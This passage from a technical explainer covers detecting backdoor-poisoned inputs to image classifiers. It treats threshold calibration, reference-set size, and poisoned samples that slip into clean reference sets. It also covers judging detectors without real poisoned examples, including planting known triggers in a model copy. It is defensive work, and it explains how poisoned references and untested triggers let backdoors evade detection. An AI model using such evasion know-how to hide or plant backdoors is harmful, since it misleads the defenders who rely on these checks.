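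The defender could instead set each class's threshold at the highest calibration score in that class. The false positive rate in each class would average 3.2%, but its 90% range would be 0.2% to 9.5%, and the worst of the ten classes would typically have a rate of about 8.6%. Separate thresholds are meant to even out the rates across classes, but the rates would still differ by chance. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% in all ten classes at once with 95% confidence, the defender can allow each class a 0.5% chance of failure. This takes 528 calibration samples per class, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

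Fitting a separate region for each class is even harder, because 30 samples are too few to estimate the covariance of 50 features without shrinkage or pooling.

A compromise is to subtract each class's average score, divide by its standard deviation, and set one threshold for the pooled results. This assumes that the scores have the same shape of distribution in every class. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical error in estimating a class's average and standard deviation from 30 samples leaves that class with a false positive rate between about 0.4% and 2.4%. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to set meaningful separate thresholds for very rare classes.

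### Choosing samples for coverage

A defender with many clean candidates can choose references instead of drawing them at random. A common method builds a greedy coreset, a small subset that represents the whole collection. It starts with one sample and repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest chosen sample is furthest away. PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects, uses this method to store fewer image features.

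Suppose eight candidates have one feature, with values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 5 and 9. Starting from 0, the method adds 9 and then 5. Every candidate is now within 1 of a chosen sample. Three candidates drawn at random would include both 5 and 9 about 11% of the time.

Choosing samples for coverage exaggerates how common unusual inputs are. Two of the eight candidates lie far from the main group, and both are among the three chosen. A Gaussian fitted to the chosen samples has a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for all eight, so a coreset can widen a simple region considerably. A nearest-neighbour detector suits this kind of selection better because it doesn't have to cover the gaps between references.

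When references are chosen for coverage, the threshold should be calibrated on a separate random sample of clean inputs. The three chosen references are at least 4 from one another, so a threshold based on the distances between them would be 4 or more. It would accept a poisoned input at 3, which is only 2 from the nearest reference. New clean inputs from the main group would usually be within about 1 of a reference, and a threshold near 1 would reject the poisoned input.

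Marteau (2017), in *Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested a related form of selection. The detector examines system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It finds the smallest number of pieces, c, copied from normal sequences, that can be joined to reproduce a new sequence of length L. The similarity is

(L − c + 1) / L

A sequence of 16 calls that requires four pieces scores 13/16, and one that requires eight scores 9/16, where a low score is suspicious. The selection procedure repeatedly adds the remaining normal sequences with the lowest similarity to the references.

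Marteau started with 833 normal sequences from the ADFA-LD collection and added 100 more at a time. AUROC rose from 84% to 93% after 500 additions and 97.5% after 1,400, then fell to 97.1%. Marteau attributes the drop to some attacks exactly matching parts of newly added normal sequences, which gave those attacks the highest possible similarity. This explanation is plausible because 11 of the 746 attacks matched in this way, enough to lower AUROC by up to 1.5 percentage points.

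The earlier rise is harder to interpret because each round made the test easier by moving the most difficult normal sequences out of the test set and into the references. Removing the 500 hardest of the 4,373 normal test sequences could raise AUROC from 84% to as much as 95%, even if adding them to the references did nothing. A fixed test set and a comparison with randomly chosen additions would show how much the selection helped.

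The leftover sequences would also make a poor calibration set. Selection removes the most unusual sequences, so a threshold based on the rest would be too strict for future inputs. Calibrating on the chosen references would instead make the threshold too loose.

### When later inputs differ from the references

Even a balanced, carefully selected set can become unrepresentative. Suppose clean scores follow the standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. If a new camera raises every clean score by 1, the rate rises to 9.2%. With more samples from the old camera, we could estimate the old threshold more precisely, but that wouldn't correct this error.

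A shift can also hide attacks. Suppose poisoned scores have the same spread but average 4, and the new camera lowers all scores by 1. The false positive rate drops to 0.04%, while the share of poisoned inputs missed rises from about 5% to 25%. A defender who monitored only false positives might think the detector had improved.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in a detector of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a classifier err. They fit the detector on clean images, used other clean images to put its two scores on a common scale, and reserved a third group to set the conformal threshold. With 5,000 calibration images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 clean images. Random variation in the two sets easily accounts for the excess.

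The threshold flagged too many clean images when they had severe but harmless changes. Yun and colleagues recalibrated it on clean images with the same changes, which brought the false positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% across five kinds of change. They recommend recalibrating whenever the classifier, the data or the preprocessing changes. A new threshold doesn't repair the scoring function, though, so detection may remain worse than before.

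The defender shouldn't just add the new samples to the old calibration set. In the camera example with higher scores, a very large set of 90% old images and 10% new ones would put the 1% threshold at about 2.59, and the detector would flag 5.6% of clean images from the new camera. Calibrating on a hundred images from the new camera alone would give an average false positive rate of 1%, although the rate would vary considerably from one set of a hundred to another.

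### Poison in the reference set

Collecting recent inputs for recalibration creates another danger, because some may carry the trigger. If a share ε of the available samples is poisoned and the defender detects none of it, a random set of n references is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1%:

| n | Chance of an entirely clean set | Expected number of poisoned references |
|---:|---:|---:|
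| 50 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

Inspecting the images may do very little to keep poison out of the clean set. *SAGE* cites tests by META-SIFT's developers in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. If inspectors missed 86% of the poisoned images and rejected no clean ones, the chance that a set of 1,000 images is entirely clean would rise only to about 0.02%.

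In the same tests, five defences that rely on clean samples failed badly when less than 1% of those samples were poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector based on image frequencies perform worse than a random baseline. *SAGE* hasn't been tested with poisoned images mislabelled as clean.

The damage from poisoned references depends on the kind of region. A sphere that must enclose every reference can fail because of a single poisoned one. If clean references run from −2.5 to 2.5 on a single feature, a poisoned one at 6 extends the accepted interval to 6, however many clean references there are. The sphere can leave out a few samples if ν is large enough, but the detector has no labels marking the poisoned ones.

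A Gaussian fit is less sensitive to a single sample in a large set. Suppose the trigger shifts a feature by δ clean standard deviations and a share ε of the references carries it. In a large set, the distance from the fitted centre to the centre of the poisoned inputs, in fitted standard deviations, is

(1 − ε)δ / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²)

For δ = 6, this distance falls from 6 with no contamination to 5.1 at 1%, 3.5 at 5% and 2.6 at 10%. The poisoned references act like the second cluster in the earlier two-cluster example. Even 1% contamination can matter when there are many features. With 50 independent features, it lowers the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a poisoned input from 86 to about 76, which is also the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

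A model with a separate Gaussian for each cluster can fail more abruptly. If it fits one Gaussian to the poisoned references, it classifies inputs with the trigger as normal.

For a nearest-neighbour detector, one poisoned reference creates a small accepted area around it. If the trigger gives all poisoned inputs similar features, that area may be enough to admit most of them. If the detector uses the distance to the fifth-nearest reference instead, at least five poisoned references must lie near an input to have the same effect. At 1% contamination, the chance that the set contains five or more is below 0.02% with 50 references but about 97% with 1,000. A larger set is therefore more vulnerable if the number of neighbours stays fixed. With 1,000 references, using the 30th-nearest would make the expected ten poisoned references insufficient.

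Greedy selection can make contamination worse because it favors unusual samples. If ten of 1,000 candidates are poisoned, a random selection of 50 includes none of them about 60% of the time. A greedy selection of 50 will probably include at least one if the poisoned candidates are far from the clean ones.

### Trimming suspicious references

Trimming removes the references with the highest anomaly scores and refits the detector to the rest. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 references, 1% contamination and δ = 6, removing the most distant 2% would discard nearly all the poison and about ten clean samples. It would also make the clean data look less spread out than they are. With a single feature, the fitted standard deviation would fall to about 0.96, and a cutoff meant to flag 1% of clean inputs would flag 1.3%. Calibrating the cutoff on separate clean samples can correct that error.

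The score used for trimming needs to suit the likely contamination. Ten references with the same trigger may lie very close together, so trimming by distance to the nearest neighbour would keep them. Distance to the twentieth-nearest neighbour would expose them if the group is far from the clean samples. Trimming may also not be enough if it applies to only one part of the fit. SET, for example, trims its references when calculating the centre, but then trains its encoder on all of them.

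Trimming conflicts with selection for coverage. If the set has only one photograph of a stop sign in snow, selection would keep it and trimming would probably discard it. Trimming 2% of 1,000 references removes only 20 images, so the defender can examine each one before discarding it. When people can't see the trigger, where an image came from may be better evidence of whether it is clean than how it looks. A defender who took the snow photograph and kept it secure has good reason to return it to the set.

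## Measuring the trade-off without poisoned examples

Held-out clean samples show how often a detector flags clean inputs, but not how often it misses poisoned ones. A defender choosing a reference-set size wants to know both. The usual substitutes for poisoned examples are the volume of the normal region, artificial outliers, a limit on the detector's complexity, and known attacks that the defender plants in a copy of the model.

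### Volume at a fixed coverage

*Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (Meeds, 2005) chooses between detectors in two steps. The first keeps only detectors whose false positive rate on held-out clean samples is close to the target, for example between 4% and 6% for a target of 5%. The second picks the detector with the smallest normal region. An overfitted detector may have a tiny region, but it fails the first step because it flags too many held-out samples. Meeds assumes that outliers are equally likely anywhere in a bounded part of the space, which makes the smallest region the best choice.

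A mass-volume curve makes the same comparison at every coverage c:

MV(c) = the smallest volume of {x : s(x) ≤ t} for which P(s(X) ≤ t) ≥ c

Here X is a random clean input, and a lower curve is better. In the earlier example with clean clusters at −4 and +4, volume is just length:

| Coverage | One Gaussian | Two Gaussians |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 12.7 | 10.3 |
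| 99.9% | 14.2 | 13.2 |

*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) likens the role of the mass-volume curve to that of the ROC curve, which plots detection against false positives when labelled anomalies are available. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (Goix, 2016) reduces the mass-volume curve to a single number, the area under it between 90% and 99.9% coverage. The range excludes 100% because the volume there can be infinite. A defender with 99 held-out samples would have to stop at 99%, because that is too few samples to locate a 99.9% threshold.

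The excess-mass curve, which Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015) introduced in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, avoids the infinite volume by charging a price u for each unit of volume:

EM(u) = the largest value of coverage − u × volume over all thresholds

At a price of 0.05, the two-Gaussian detector scores 0.57 and the single Gaussian 0.39, where higher is better.

Goix tested whether comparing detectors by these curves gives the same results as comparing them on labelled anomalies. Fitting three detectors to normal data from each of 12 datasets gave 36 pairs to compare. The mass-volume score agreed with AUROC about which detector was better in 75% of the pairs and the excess-mass score in 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Both scores are therefore useful but far from reliable. On Wilt, a collection of measurements of diseased and healthy trees, the one-class SVM had the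 best mass-volume score (the smallest area) but the worst AUROC, 32.5%. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may form a cluster close to the normal data. Poisoned inputs that share a trigger could easily form such a cluster too.

### Why volume is hard to measure in high dimensions

The simplest way to measure a region is to scatter random points in a box around it and count how many land inside, but this quickly fails as the number of dimensions grows. Meeds illustrates this with a ball that just fits inside a cube. The ball fills 79% of the square in two dimensions, 0.25% of the cube in ten and about 0.000002% in 20. Of 100,000 random points, about 249 would land inside the ball in ten dimensions and almost certainly none in 20. A fine grid has the same problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

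Meeds describes better algorithms, which use random walks and need an amount of computation that grows only as a power of the dimension. Successive improvements cut that power from 23 to 4. However, the theory covers only convex regions, and a region that follows several clusters isn't convex.

A sphere or an ellipse has an exact volume formula, but volumes are hard to interpret when there are many features. For example, when a Mahalanobis detector with 50 Gaussian features and a correct 1% threshold is fitted to 100 samples, its region typically has about six million times the volume of the ideal one. This is equivalent to making the region 37% wider in every direction. The d-th root of the volume, where d is the number of features, is therefore a sensible summary. Volumes are also comparable only in the same feature space, so Meeds measures every detector in the original input space, which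 for images has thousands of dimensions.

Goix avoids the problem by drawing five features at random, fitting and scoring the detector on those alone, and averaging the results over 50 repeats. This tests the fitting method rather than the detector that the defender will deploy, and it ignores any pattern that involves more than five features. It may also miss a trigger that breaks the relationship between just two features, because with 50 features, any given pair has a one-in-three chance of appearing together in at least one of the 50 draws.

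### Artificial outliers

Scattering random points also directly imitates an attack. The share of these points that a detector accepts measures the volume of its acceptance region, so this test gives the same information as a mass-volume curve. Goix warns that people who use it often generate too few points to estimate the volume, which makes their detectors look better than they are.

Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, draw the outliers from a sphere fitted around the clean data, which wastes fewer points than a box. They choose the kernel width and ν of an SVDD detector to minimise

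λ × (support vectors / n) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted)

Support vectors are the reference samples on or outside the boundary, and their share estimates the false positive rate. The weight λ was ½.

Tax and Duin tried this on image textures, with 400 clean patches of one texture and 100,000 artificial outliers. They then tested the chosen detector on patches of a different texture:

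| Features | Outliers drawn from | Clean patches flagged | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 160 | Sphere | 4.9% | 0.00% | 42% |
| 35 | Sphere | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 12 | Sphere | 6.5% | 5.0% | 16% |
| 12 | Box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 51% |

With 160 features, the detector rejected essentially every artificial outlier but accepted two-fifths of the real ones. The artificial outliers all fell so far from the clean data that widening the region let in almost none of them, so the procedure chose a region that was little more than a sphere. Twelve other settings, chosen by hand, also accepted at most 0.02% of artificial outliers, but they accepted between 0.6% and 42% of real ones, so the artificial outliers could not be used to choose among them.

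Using fewer features fixes the counting problem but not the assumption that outliers spread evenly. On another pair of textures, the detector accepted 9.9% of artificial outliers and 98.9% of real ones. The target texture was made of straws and the other of shorter straws, whose features lay inside the target's region. The same problem appears in the two-cluster example. If artificial outliers spread evenly from −10 to 10, the single Gaussian accepts 63% of them at a 1% false positive rate and the two-Gaussian model accepts 52%. These rates rank the detectors correctly but make them look similar, even though the single Gaussian accepts all the poison at 0 and the two-Gaussian model accepts none.

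### Consistency on clean data

*A consistency-based model selection for one-class classification* (Tax and Müller, 2004) proposes a rule that needs no outliers. The defender makes the detector steadily more complex, for instance by narrowing its kernel, until it becomes inconsistent, meaning that it flags noticeably more held-out clean samples than it should.

A software version for one-class SVMs, *consistent_ocsvm*, estimates the false positive rate by tenfold cross-validation and compares it with a limit, set at the target rate plus two standard deviations. If these are binomial standard deviations, a 10% target gives a limit of 13% with 400 samples and 18.5% with 50. By default, the function returns the first setting whose estimated rate exceeds the limit rather than the last one within it, so a cautious defender should change that option.

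The rule works poorly for low targets and small sets. With a 1% target and 50 samples, the limit is 3.8%, so the rule allows one flagged sample but not two. It also uses complexity as a proxy for compactness and does not account for where an attack might land. However, a larger reference set can support a narrower kernel, so a defender who reruns the selection as n grows, instead of keeping the width that suited 50 samples, may get a tighter region.

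### Planting known attacks

A more realistic test uses actual triggers. The defender copies the model and briefly fine-tunes the copy on a mix of clean inputs and inputs that carry a chosen trigger and a chosen wrong label. After checking that the backdoor works and that accuracy on clean inputs has not dropped, the defender fits the detector to the copy's features for clean inputs and measures how many triggered inputs it catches at a fixed false positive rate. To test a filter for training data, the defender would instead plant doctored examples in a trusted dataset and train a new model on it.

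This avoids both the volume problem and the assumption of evenly spread outliers, but it assumes that the real attack resembles the planted one. Meeds notes that in computer networks, a system trained to recognise known attacks stays vulnerable to new ones. A backdoor detector can also do well on one attack and badly on another, as SET did in Liu and Zhang's tests.

The copy may also differ from the compromised model, because a backdoor added through brief extra training may disturb the features more, or in different layers, than one learned from the start. If the original already contains an attacker's backdoor, the copy will contain it too.

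A thousand images with the same yellow square test a detector against only one attack. A detector that catches all five of five different planted attacks could still miss up to 45% of future attacks, at 95% confidence, even if those attacks are random draws from the same population. Real attackers don't choose at random, and one who knows the usual test triggers will avoid them. A failed test is more informative, because a detector that misses a planted yellow square has a gap that an attacker could use.

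Planted attacks also become less useful as tests once the defender has tuned the detector on them. It helps to hold out a whole type of attack, such as image warping, and test on it only after fixing the reference-set size and all other settings.

### Separating size from variety

SET's ablation couldn't separate the number of clean samples from their variety or from luck in training. An experiment that does so needs several thousand clean samples, so it suits the developers of a detector, or a defender working with a public collection, better than someone with a few hundred images. It could run as follows:

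1. Sort the clean samples into clusters by something recorded in advance, such as class, camera or weather. Set aside a calibration set and a test set with the mix of clusters expected in use, and keep both the same throughout.
2. Shuffle the remaining samples and fit the detector to the first 50, 100, 200, 400 and so on. Because these subsets are nested, each step shows the effect of adding samples to a set that is otherwise unchanged.
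3. Give every fit the same number of training updates.
4. Repeat with at least 20 shuffles, and with several random starting weights for each.
5. Repeat at the same sizes with samples from one cluster only, using each cluster in turn, and then with equal numbers from every cluster.

The last step needs equal numbers because larger random draws also tend to be more varied. With fixed shares, any change along the curve is due to size, and any gap between the curves at the same n is due to variety.

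In the two-cluster example, if the references come from one cluster, the curve would stay flat at an AUROC of about 50%, because the poison scores higher than that cluster and lower than the other. If the references come from both clusters, the curve would stay flat at 0% with one Gaussian and at nearly 100% with two.

With a fixed 2,000 updates of 50 samples each, training goes through a set of 100 samples 1,000 times but a set of 400 only 250 times, so the smaller set may overfit through repetition. A second series with the same number of passes for every set size would show how much this matters. If AUROC varies between fits with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 20 independent fits has a standard error of 2.2 points. That is small enough to detect a drop of the size that SET reported, but not one of two or three points.

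Four graphs against n would show most of what a defender needs, each with one line per kind of reference set and the spread over repeats:

- the false positive rate at the deployed threshold, overall and for each cluster
- the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, for each planted attack
- AUROC for each planted attack
- the d-th root of the region's volume at a fixed coverage, in a feature space that doesn't change with n

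The graphs are more informative together than separately. If the false positive rate changes while AUROC stays flat, the cause is the threshold. If volume grows while detection holds steady, the region has expanded into an area that contains none of the planted attacks. If an explanation like the one Li and colleagues give for SET is correct, volume will rise and detection will fall together, and only when new clusters enter the set.

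A false positive rate near 1% needs a large test set. Even 2,500 clean samples leave a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

### A plan for 400 clean samples

With only 400 clean samples, a defender can't afford to hold many back just to measure the false positive rate. These are the 95% confidence intervals for a measured rate of 1%:

| Clean samples flagged | 95% interval for the true rate |
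|---:|---:|
| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 of 200 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 4 of 400 | 0.3% to 2.5% |

Even if all 400 clean samples were used for testing, a detector with an actual false positive rate of 2% would flag four or fewer of them about 10% of the time. The samples are better used for calibration, because the threshold's rank among the calibration samples determines the distribution of the false positive rate without a separate test. The 400 samples therefore need to be split into only two parts, one for fitting and one for calibration.

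The table shows some ways to divide them for a 1% target, using the Mahalanobis detector with 50 Gaussian features. As before, the shift is the number of standard deviations a trigger must move an input for its average score to reach the threshold.

| Fit | Calibrate | Threshold | Shift needed | False positive rate, 90% of calibration sets |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 301 | 99 | Highest score | 5.5 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
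| 201 | 199 | 2nd highest | 5.7 | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 101 | 299 | 3rd highest | 6.6 | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| 101 | 299 | Highest score | 7.4 | 0.02% to 1.0% |

The split of 201 and 199 looks best unless the defender needs a guarantee on the false positive rate. Its detection is only slightly weaker than when fitting on 301, and a very high false positive rate is less likely. Only the last row keeps the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but its detection is much weaker.

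The defender should make the split at random before scoring anything, then leave the 199 calibration samples alone until the detector is final. Trying several designs on them and keeping the one with the lowest threshold would make the false positive rate higher than it appears. All design work should therefore use the other 201 samples. The defender can fit the detector to random subsets of 75, 100 and 150 of these, score the rest, and repeat this over many draws. Subsets of 150 leave only 51 samples to score, so comparisons should use a coverage of about 90% rather than 99%. For each subset size, the defender records the region's volume at that coverage and the detection rate for the worst planted attack.

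If both measures are still improving between 100 and 150 samples, new clean samples should go mainly into the fitting set. Once the improvement is smaller than the spread between draws, they should go into the calibration set. In the Gaussian example, raising the fitting set from 101 to 201 samples cuts the required shift by 0.9, but the next two hundreds cut it by only 0.2 and 0.1. A defender who has fitted on 201 samples should therefore add the next 100 to the calibration set. This brings the calibration set to 299 samples, enough for the 95% guarantee at a required shift of about 6.3 instead of 7.4.

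If detection gets worse as the subsets grow, the defender should stop adding to the fitting set and check which clusters the latest samples came from. A more flexible region may fix the problem. If it doesn't, the smaller fitting set is better. New samples can still be used for calibration.

If a new kind of clean input, such as stop signs in the first snow of the year, causes a run of false alarms, the defender should split the new photographs at random between the fitting and calibration sets. Putting the highest-scoring ones in the fitting set and the rest in the calibration set would make the threshold too low, and the detector would keep rejecting stop signs in snow.

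Once the detector is in use, ordinary traffic provides a much larger test sample. If the false positive rate is 1%, 10,000 clean inputs will produce about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. As long as poisoned inputs are rare, the overall alarm rate is close to the false positive rate, so the defender can tell within days whether the threshold is roughly right.
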